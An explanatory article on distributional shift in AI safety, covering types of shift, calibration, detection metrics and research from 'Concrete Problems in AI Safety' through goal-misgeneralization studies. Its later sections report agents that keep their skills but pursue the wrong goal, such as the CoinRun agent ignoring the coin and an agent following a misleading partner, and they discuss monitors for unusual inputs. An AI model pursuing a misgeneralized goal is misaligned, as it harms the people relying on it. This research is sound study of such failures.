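# Distributional shift as an AI safety problem: its early framing and the difficulty of detecting it in deployment

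## What a trained model assumes about its data

Distributional shift is a difference between the data developers use to train a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. For example, developers may spend years tuning an email spam filter on existing spam, only for spammers to have changed the form of their messages by the time the filter runs on real inboxes. The filter still sorts every message, but its output may not show that it now sorts them badly.

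Statisticians had worked on distributional shift for years before it became a topic in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause unintended harm and how to prevent it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five practical research problems about accidents. A system is expected to make more mistakes on unfamiliar data. The greater worry is that it may make them with no error message, alarm or drop in stated confidence. Detecting a change in the data and deciding how to respond both rely on a few ideas from statistics.

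### Fitting a model and testing it

A model, in this context, is a rule that takes an input x (an email, an X-ray, a question) and gives an output, such as a label or a probability. Developers start with a large family of candidate rules, for instance all possible settings of the numbers inside a neural network, and with a collection of examples (x, y) in which y is the right answer. A loss function puts a number on how bad each prediction is. Training is then a search for a rule f whose average loss on the n examples is low:

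average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, according to *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. The developers want to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over everything the source of the data could produce. They have only a sample from that source, so they minimise the empirical risk instead and hope that the two are close.

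A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will predict well on new examples. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares relying on it to choosing an archer for a competition by asking every candidate for a single shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by luck. Likewise, a large family of candidate rules contains many that fit the training examples by luck. The standard remedy is to keep some examples out of the selection and measure the chosen rule on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

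Hoeffding's inequality, one of the basic tools in Seldin's book, limits how far the error rate measured on held-out examples is likely to be from the true error rate. With m held-out examples, the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). For 10,000 examples and a gap of two percentage points, that is about 0.0007. The bound holds regardless of how the model works inside or how hard the task is.

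The guarantee requires the examples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that one example gives no information about which will come next; ten thousand photographs of the same three dogs would violate it. "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same source, and for the guarantee to apply in deployment, that must include the examples the model meets there. Write p0 for the training distribution, the source of the training and held-out data, and p* for the deployment distribution, the source of the data in use. The assumption is that p* = p0. When it fails, the 10,000 held-out examples still estimate the error rate under p0 to within two points, but on their own they put no limit on the error rate under p*, and neither would another million examples from p0.

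Dive into Deep Learning describes two cases in which the training data did not represent the conditions of use. A company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned the texture. Separately, a start-up wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of that age, so it collected blood from university students instead. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Testing on a held-out tenth of those samples would not have revealed the problem, because that tenth would also have consisted of older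 patients and young students, and the score would still have been near-perfect.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution over examples fixes how often each pair of input and answer occurs. One can break it into two parts in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and p(x|y) is how likely each input is for a given answer. The usual names for kinds of shift depend on which of these distributions change and which stay the same.

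Under covariate shift, the inputs (which statisticians call covariates) change in frequency, but the right answer for each input stays the same. In symbols, p*(x) differs from p0(x), but p*(y|x) = p0(y|x). Suppose a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from their smoking habits, and the government then bans smoking in public places. Habits change across the population, but the risk that goes with a given habit does not. Amos Storkey, who gives this example in his chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, concludes that a model that has learned the true risk for every habit needs no correction. Covariate shift becomes a problem when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship will lie close to the curve where most of the training data were, but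 it can be far off where the new data are.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. In symbols, p*(y) differs from p0(y), but p*(x|y) = p0(x|y). During a winter flu wave, a larger share of the people in a doctor's waiting room have flu, but flu causes the same fever and cough as it did in autumn. Much of the older literature calls this prior probability shift.

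With concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so that p*(y|x) differs from p0(y|x). Americans in different regions use different words for the same soft drinks, so a translation system that picks the normal word for one region will pick an odd one for another. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which, from tomorrow, every "cat" is called a "dog" and the reverse, while the animals and photographs stay the same. Someone who sees only the photographs cannot tell that anything has changed. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, rank concept shift as the hardest of the three kinds of shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) agrees, on the grounds that the change comes from outside the learning procedure and that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the answers mean.

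The kind of shift to expect depends partly on what causes what. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie covariate shift to problems where the input causes the answer, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift to problems where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. This is a helpful guide, but real changes may not fit it. If a hospital buys a diagnostic model from abroad, its patients, disease rates and diagnostic conventions may all differ from those in the model's training data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues noted such combinations for completeness but set them aside as rarer and, at the time, "impossible to solve".

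The scheme also does not cover inputs outside the training data. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. If p0 contains no cartoons, p0(y|x) is undefined for them, so we cannot tell from the training distribution whether the right answer has changed. This means we cannot establish from p0 that the change is covariate shift, even though a cartoon cat is still a cat. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined and cannot be estimated from data. The paper proposes a replacement measure that avoids this problem. The cartoons are clearly out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning they come from a source other than the training distribution.

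This vocabulary comes from outside AI safety. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which also proposed giving more weight to the training examples most typical of the new setting. A 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gave the wider field the name "dataset shift".

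### A screening test in two populations

Label shift can make a model's predictions much less reliable even when the model hasn't changed. An example is a medical test that gives the right result for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, and is used on 1,000 people in each of two places.

| | 10% of people are sick | 1% of people are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 100 | 10 |
| Sick people who test positive | 90 | 9 |
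| Healthy people | 900 | 990 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 90 | 99 |
| All positives | 180 | 108 |
| Share of positives who are sick | 50% | about 8% |

The test itself has not changed. It reacts to sick blood and to healthy blood exactly as before, which is the condition p*(x|y) = p0(x|y). But a positive result used to mean an even chance of disease, and now it means about one chance in twelve. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula, which *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives. With a for the share of sick people the test gets right, b for the share of healthy people it gets right, and q for the share of the population that is sick, the share of positives who are sick is

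aq / (aq + (1 − b)(1 − q))

The same effect occurs in real screening programmes. *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence* discusses a test for depression that correctly classifies 90% of people who have it and 85% of people who don't. The share of its positive results that are correct rises from 40% when 10% of patients are depressed to more than 80% when 45% are.

Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because it stays at 90% (900 people out of 1,000) in both columns of the table even as positive results become much less reliable. Anyone who knows the new disease rate can easily correct for the change by putting the new q into the formula, but usually nobody knows it. Practice is also a little messier than this textbook case. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* points out that study design and population factors can make the 90% figures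 themselves vary with how common the disease is.

### Calibration

If the laboratory prints "50% chance of disease" on every positive result, the statement is accurate in the population with many sick people but badly overconfident in the population with few. It is calibrated only in the first. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and so on for every other level. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with ten predictions at confidence 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are correct, but not if only four are.

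To check calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The table does this with invented figures for a classifier that gives 1,000 answers on familiar data and 1,000 on shifted data.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share correct, familiar data | Share correct, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 61% | 45% |
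| 70% | 200 | 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 200 | 79% | 60% |
| 90% | 400 | 90% | 70% |

The common summary figure is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. This error is 0.4 percentage points for the familiar data and 19 for the shifted data. The classifier's average stated confidence is 78% in both cases, while its accuracy drops from 78% to 59%. The failure is silent because someone monitoring only the average confidence would see no change.

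Neural networks need not be overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some modern families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. But calibration depends on the distribution, and like accuracy, good calibration under p0 does not automatically carry over to p*. Calibration alone also does not make predictions useful. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not help distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

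### Scoring a detector

The forecaster fails to tell wet days from dry ones. That ability needs a separate measure, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases a detector catches against the share of negative cases it flags by mistake, for every possible alarm threshold. The positive cases may be OOD inputs, wrong answers, or anything else worth catching. The area under the curve is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can do well on it and badly on calibration, or the reverse. For example, halving every confidence a well-calibrated model reports would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

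AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to pick one. Researchers who study OOD detection therefore often report FPR@95 as well. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and then count the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts as familiar. Lower is better. (The letters stand for "false positive rate", which is confusing until one knows that "positive" here means "familiar".)

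A detector can look good on one measure and mediocre on the other. Suppose its scores for familiar inputs form a bell curve, and those for OOD inputs form another of the same width, centered two standard deviations higher. Its AUROC is 0.92, but its FPR@95 is 36%, meaning it accepts more than a third of the OOD inputs as familiar.

Like the screening test's figures, neither of these figures accounts for how rare positive cases are. If the detector processes 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are foreign, it catches 64 of the foreign inputs. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 familiar ones, which produces 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 80 is real.

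## How the 2016 paper stated the problem

When the training and deployment distributions differ, a model that scores well on held-out data may still perform badly in use. In a June 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley presented this as one of five AI safety problems. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper, Olah (2016) called all five problems minor at the time but important for future systems.

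Amodei and colleagues consider developers who train a model on a distribution p0 and deploy it on a possibly different distribution p*. The developers have plenty of labelled examples from p0 but few or none from p*, and most of the difficulty comes from this shortage. With 10,000 labelled examples from p*, they could measure the error rate there as precisely as they could under p0 with the same number of held-out examples, and retrain the model if the result was poor. Without labels, they see only the inputs and the model's outputs, with nothing to show which outputs are wrong. Amodei and colleagues chose this version of the problem for simplicity and mention others, such as one in which the data keep changing while the model keeps learning.

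"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" then sets the goal that the model "performs reasonably" on p*, meaning that it often performs well on p* and can detect when it is performing badly. Ideally, it would then act conservatively or request human help.

A system can meet one part without the other. A transcription system that gets 97% of words right on a noisy street but does not flag the 3% it gets wrong meets only the first part, performing well. If it got only half the words right but marked the other half as doubtful, it would meet only the second, detecting its own errors. The second part matters because developers cannot prepare a model for every setting, and a model that flags its own failures may still be safe to use in settings where it fails.

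The definition puts no numbers on "often" or "reasonably", and knowing when performance is bad could mean detecting unfamiliar inputs, separating right answers from wrong ones, or estimating the overall error rate on p*. Amodei's own example, in a podcast printed in Conn's *Transcript* (2016), was about unfamiliar inputs. Google's photo app had labelled people of colour as gorillas, which he attributed partly to training photographs that showed mostly white people. He thought the app should have detected that the photographs it mislabelled were unlike its training data and been very careful about labelling them.

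### Why the failure can be silent

Amodei and colleagues compare a model on new data to a person flying an aeroplane or looking after children for the first time. Some mistakes are inevitable, but a person who recognises their inexperience will take more care. They worry that a trained model may not. They argue that when the data in use differ from the training data, the model becomes less accurate, but its stated confidence does not fall to match. Human review and automatic safety checks depend on that confidence, so harmful mistakes go through without anyone being alerted. Each step in this argument depends on a condition that may not hold.

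Amodei and colleagues note that p0 and p* are rarely identical in practice. The difference is a problem only when it affects performance on the task. For example, Tuesday's email differs slightly from Monday's, but a spam filter will usually handle both equally well.

Accuracy falls only if the model relied on something that has changed. A model that had learned the true lung-cancer risk for every smoking habit would lose no accuracy when people's habits changed. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that has learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well. In an office, the same materials could do a lot of damage. The office may also contain pets, which the robot has never met and may try to wash with soap. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, had cited a measured case the year before in his essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety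 of AI Systems*. A classifier for picking out names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset but 58% accurate on another that looked much the same.

The claim about confidence has the least support in the paper. Some of the authors had seen speech systems trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones, but they report no measurements. Such mistakes are plausible because a network's confidence also comes from training on p0, and ordinary training does not penalise high confidence on kinds of input that never appear there. But this doesn't show that confidence must stay high, and the authors say only that systems "may" wrongly assume they are doing well.

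The argument also holds if the model's confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, but by too little. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that gives a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a doctor whenever the model's confidence is below 80% (an invented threshold), and then buys a new scanner. If the model's confidence falls on the new scans but stays above 80%, its wrong diagnoses won't be sent to a doctor.

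| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers from the model | 50 | 200 |
| Scans sent to a doctor | 150 | 170 |
| Wrong answers among those | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong answers no doctor sees | 10 | 140 |

The doctors' workload rises by 13%, which could pass for ordinary variation, while the number of mistakes they never see rises fourteenfold.

This happens only if the hospital relies on the model's confidence alone. If the hospital also sent doctors a random 5% of the scans that the model was confident about, they would expect to find about seven mistakes in 42 scans, where before they would usually have found one or none. That would reveal the problem fairly quickly, although most of the mistakes would still have gone through by then.

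Automatic checks are less useful if they are learned models too. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot whose safety check depends on whether its visual system classifies a route as clear. If the check was trained on the same kind of data as the rest of the robot, both may fail in an unfamiliar scene. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of dangers will together miss 0.25%. If they miss the same dangers, they will together still miss 5%.

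Finally, a system's mistake causes harm only if it takes effect before someone corrects it. A person dictating a letter sees the wrong word on the screen and fixes it. At the other extreme, the paper describes an agent that helps run a power grid. The agent wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power, concludes that more is urgently needed and that an overload is unlikely, and overloads the grid. Amodei and colleagues accept that systems which only make recommendations have relatively limited potential to cause harm. Their argument is therefore strongest for systems that act on their own and much weaker where a competent person checks every output.

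Even when all these conditions hold, the argument shows only that silent failures can happen, not how often they do. Amodei and colleagues recognise this and ask for better ways to detect such failures and, eventually, for statistical assurances about their frequency.

### An accident that starts in training

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper lists attacks on a system and the deliberate use of AI to hurt people as separate problems.

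"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, for example by rewarding a robot for moving a box without penalizing it for breaking the vase in its path. Or the objective may be right but impractical to check often, for example because only the owner can say whether an object on the floor is rubbish. Distributional shift belongs to the remaining group, in which the objective is right and the system would behave well if its beliefs were perfect. An office robot's designers may have correctly specified "clean the floor and damage nothing", but the robot still does damage because its training taught it the wrong thing about what harsh cleaners do to an office.

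The abstract describes this last group as undesirable behaviour "during the learning process". That fits the group's other member, safe exploration, which covers problems like a robot trying out a wet mop on an electrical socket while it is still learning, but it is an odd description of distributional shift, where the harm usually comes after training. The main text better describes the problem as bad decisions that come from too little training data, poorly chosen training data, or a model too simple for the task.

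Amodei's explanation in the podcast that Conn published partly reconciles the two. He compared the systems in this group to a child who has never touched a stove and doesn't know that pressing a button could burn someone. He said the danger is that a system does something harmful while it is "not fully trained". A model that is given new data may have finished training in the ordinary sense but still not be fully trained for its current situation. On that reading, the fault arises during the learning process, even if the harm comes years later.

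### Proposed approaches

Amodei and colleagues review several families of methods. One assumes covariate shift, which nobody can test without labels, and either reweights the training examples to resemble the new data or assumes that the true rule is among the candidate rules. Very flexible models make the latter assumption more plausible, but with finite data developers can choose only among fairly simple rules, which may not include the true one. Other methods use partially specified models, which make assumptions about only some features of the data. These include unsupervised risk estimation, which could in principle reveal a high error rate even where accurate prediction is hopeless. Developers can also train a model on many distributions at once and hope that it performs well on a new one, as one of the authors had found in speech recognition. The paper also discusses asking people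 for help and switching to conservative policies after detecting a problem, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that had combined such policies with detection.

The paper also offers two general ways of thinking about the problem. One is counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if the world had been different in some respect. A distributional shift is one such difference. The paper develops the other, machine learning with contracts, in more detail.

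In software, a component's contract specifies the result it will return if the program calling it meets certain conditions. A square-root routine, for instance, must return a correct answer for any number that isn't negative. The usual, unwritten contract for a trained model is that it performs well if the test distribution p* equals the training distribution p0. Amodei and colleagues call this contract "extremely brittle", because the condition is rare in practice and difficult to check. The square-root routine can check its condition on each call, but a model can't, because p* = p0 is a condition on the source of the data, and a single input can't settle whether it holds.

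The authors would like systems that work under weaker conditions that are also easier to reason about. Their simplest example is a variant of linear regression:

y = w·x + v, where the average of v is zero for every x

Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery time y from distance x. The noise v, from traffic, weather and so on, can have any distribution as long as it averages zero at each distance. The firm can then estimate the coefficient w from short trips and use it for long ones, however much the mix of distances changes. The contract no longer requires p* = p0, only that the noise still averages zero at each distance.

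Reachability analysis gives a different kind of contract, in which the system may do whatever works best provided that a known conservative policy could always bring it back to a safe region. For example, a drone may dive towards the ground as long as it can still pull out in time. This limits the harm from the drone's mistakes without requiring it to be right about everything.

Weaker contracts make silent failure less likely but don't rule it out, and they are still only useful if someone can tell when their conditions have failed. If long deliveries use motorways, they take less time per kilometre than short ones, and the noise around the line fitted to short trips no longer averages zero. The firm can't detect this without recorded times for long trips. Likewise, the drone's guarantee depends on an accurate model of how it flies, and strong wind may make that model inaccurate.

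### The speech experiment

The paper proposes testing the second half of its goal in speech recognition, where its authors had seen the problem themselves. Researchers would train a state-of-the-art speech system on a standard dataset and then run it on other test sets, such as noisy or accented speech. The system's results on these sets would need to be well calibrated, though not necessarily good, and its performance on the original data should not get worse.

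This is a sensible first experiment because it tests whether a system can recognize its failures separately from whether it can avoid them. Researchers have the correct transcripts for the test sets, so they can score the result exactly, and the system's transcription errors do little harm.

However, a system could pass without being very useful. If its confidence in every word of a recording were the average accuracy for that level of background noise, it would be well calibrated but couldn't show a listener which words to doubt, so a researcher would also need to measure its AUROC. Developers might also tune the system to the accents and noises in the test sets, and a new kind of noise could then make it overconfident again.

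Amodei and colleagues seem to have had something like this second risk in mind, because they want a method that works on more than one kind of task. They suggest that if a single method could consistently estimate a model's performance on new distributions in speech, sentiment analysis, and computer vision, people could be more confident in how that method handles novel inputs. They also propose an environment in which an agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task, so that researchers can study how the agent should act on its estimates of its own transcription errors.

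### Precursors in 2015 and a parallel agenda in 2016

Most of these ideas had appeared elsewhere in the previous eighteen months. In January 2015 an open letter, eventually signed by more than 8,000 people, called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The document that accompanied it, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), approached the problem through formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. It describes such proofs as having the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a valid proof can still do harm if ψ was the wrong requirement or if φ is false in the real world. The document also notes that the guarantees of statistical learning theory mostly cover independent and identically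 distributed (i.i.d.) data, a setting it calls "somewhat unrealistic".

This is close to the contracts view, with p* = p0 in the role of φ. The main difference is that Russell and colleagues, when discussing false assumptions, do not ask for a system that can tell when φ has failed. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document, asks how a system's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to "radically new contexts", and says that little work on this existed.

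In his essay, also from 2015, Steinhardt treats the matter as ordinary engineering. He argues that researchers should put at least as much thought into building an AI as into building a bridge, and that machine learning does not yet meet even that standard. Two of the weaknesses he lists are directly about shift. Models are fragile, because they can perform arbitrarily badly when the distribution changes. They are also poorly understood, because researchers know very few practically useful conditions under which a model trained in one situation will work in another. He discusses global catastrophes separately, later in the essay. The 2016 paper kept this practical emphasis and credits his writing, along with a 2015 blog by Paul Christiano, another co-author, as inspiration for parts of it.

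The closest parallel came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies risks from very advanced AI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists eight research topics, starting with inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is for a system to detect when its training data do not determine how to classify a new case, and to ask a person. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a talk for a general audience, explains only this topic in technical detail.

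Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but it has learned to measure brightness, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. This story may not be true, but they report a similar one from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory made its microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and its classifier learned to recognise the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

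Taylor and colleagues consider the underlying technical challenge to be the same as in the 2016 paper, but their framing changes where one looks for the problem. A shift is a difference between two sources of data, so it can only show up once there is something to compare with p0. The ambiguity in the tank photographs is present from the start, so a good enough system could notice before deployment that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks under cloud and request some. Taylor and colleagues also apply the idea of ambiguity to cases where the training data do not settle what people want. Amodei and colleagues treat the lack of feedback about the objective as a separate problem.

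The 2016 paper also sets a much higher standard. It seeks guarantees that, after a certain period, a system will make no significant mistakes, because in some settings a single error could be catastrophic. By that standard, a method that includes the right answer in its list of possible answers 95% of the time is not good enough.

In his 2015 posts, Christiano also argues, as Taylor and colleagues summarise it, that safety techniques that do not scale with a system's intelligence will open a gap between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. A system that stops to ask a person every few minutes might be very safe, but its owners would be tempted to replace it with one that asks less often. Any solution that relies on asking people therefore has to limit the number of questions.

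Taylor and colleagues give particular attention to one existing framework that does so, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. The learner keeps a set of candidate rules that fit everything it has seen. It answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a person. In the simplest case, there are N candidate rules, one of them is correct, and people never mislabel anything. The correct rule always stays in the set, so any answer all the rules agree on is right. Each answer from a person eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most N − 1 questions. In the tank example, the rules "tank type" and "brightness" disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner asks, and the person's answer eliminates "brightness".

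This argument makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it holds under any change in their distribution. In this narrow case, the learner meets both parts of the 2016 goal. But the restrictions are severe. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite ones, and not for anything like a neural network. The correct rule also has to be in the set from the start. Suppose the set contains only "brightness" and "length of shadows". Both rules would classify an American tank in bright sunshine as Soviet, and because they agree, the learner would give the wrong answer without asking anyone.

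## How later safety research redrew the problem

The 2016 paper called for systems that perform well on new data and detect when they are performing badly. It proposed a test in speech recognition, where a mistake is a wrong word. Later researchers worked more with agents, which take actions instead of labeling inputs, and some of an agent's mistakes do not show up as low accuracy or misplaced confidence.

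### The lava world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight safety problems as small games on grids of at most ten by ten cells. The players are reinforcement learning agents, which gradually learn by trial and error to prefer actions that earn a higher numerical reward.

In the game about distributional shift, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It trains on a single map, then faces test maps it has never seen, where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in ten steps therefore scores about 40, while one that wanders until time runs out scores −100.

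Leike and colleagues trained two recent algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, 20 times each, with a million steps per run. They dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable. On the test maps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

The agents trained on a single map because practising on many maps, with the bridge in different places, would have made a moved bridge familiar, and the test would have required little generalisation. Leike and colleagues suggest two ways to pass it. An agent could sense the lava as it goes and steer around it, or it could learn to stay as far from the lava as possible, so that a small change in the map does no harm. Neither requires the agent to realise that the map has changed, and the game gives no points for realising it, so the test leaves out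 the second half of the 2016 goal, which was to notice such changes.

Leike and colleagues also argue that shift is probably less urgent than faulty rewards. They call shift a robustness problem, meaning that the reward measures what the designers want but the agent fails to collect it. A more robust agent would collect more reward, so the agent has an incentive to improve. It has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward. However, the incentive to become more robust affects an agent only while it is still learning. The lava agents failed almost completely on the test maps and could not learn from it because their training was over.

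### Robustness and monitoring as separate problems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) brought detection back, but under a different heading. The paper does not list distributional shift as a separate problem. It places withstanding unusual events under robustness and identifying them under monitoring. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

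In its section on robustness, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) discusses rare events that matter a great deal. A self-driving car must stop at a stop sign, but not at one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Collecting more data had not solved this by 2021, even for driving systems trained on petabytes of it. The section on monitoring calls for detectors that flag unusual inputs and for models that can accurately assess their "domain of competence", the set of inputs they can handle. It describes calibration as harder on data unlike the training data than on typical data.

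The split also changed who is supposed to notice the problem. In the 2016 paper, the system itself was supposed to detect its poor performance and become cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues write mostly about human operators, whom they compare to the staff of a nuclear power plant or an aircraft carrier. A detector warns the operators and may trigger a fail-safe policy. It needs a low rate of false alarms because operators who hear too many stop reacting to them. It also has to catch people who misuse a system in new ways and may try to hide it, whereas the 2016 paper set deliberate misuse aside.

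Researchers can measure progress on the two problems separately, but some failures don't fit well under either. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention one kind, which they call competent errors, such as when a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card books one to the wrong city.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

The clearest demonstration of such an error comes from CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward, and the agent could learn either.

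For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Counting coins is a poor way to detect this, because many coins lie in the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

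The agent's behaviour was consistent with a goal of either going right or reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the agent could walk through. It reached the wall 114 times and continued through to the other side every time. The training method uses an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate, however, was highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor and critic had thus learned different wrong goals, even though the reward was correct throughout.

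#### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

The lava agents failed because their skills stopped working. An agent can also keep its skills and use them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in the same agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, a partner often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that took a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around every obstacle and lost points at one sphere after another. The agent could see these penalties in its input but did not change course. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so in this case skill made the result worse.

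Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test. Take a path τ that the agent followed, and compare how well two explanations fit it. Under one, the agent was heading for some goal, which may be any goal at all. Under the other, it was following a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall", with no goal behind it. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

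where "device" stands for the fixed rule. They tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. For paths that led reliably to the wrong place, the probability that a goal-directed agent had produced them was 0.9999. For paths that imitated an agent that had lost its skill, it was about 0.07. The researchers had constructed these paths themselves, so the test shows that the definition can separate clear cases. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

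A more practical check is to score the agent on the suspected wrong goal as well as the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for a game in which an agent collects keys but earns a reward only for opening chests. It reports how many keys the agent carries. The relevant levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

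#### Why more data of the same kind does not help

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. This fix is easy, but it only helps a developer who already suspects that the coin's position matters. Shah and colleagues point out that any training set has many features that never vary, and nobody can list them all. An assistant trained before 2020 to arrange one person's social life might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange what that person prefers, because no example from before the pandemic would have distinguished the two.

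The same gap can remain even when every training label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers this case, in which a system may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both methods give the right answer on all the training data, and they differ only in cases where the engineer would be wrong.

The problem also occurs outside games. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of requesting the values of two unknown letters and then doing a sum. They then gave it sums without letters. For 6 + 2, its first response was "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to produce at least one question before answering.

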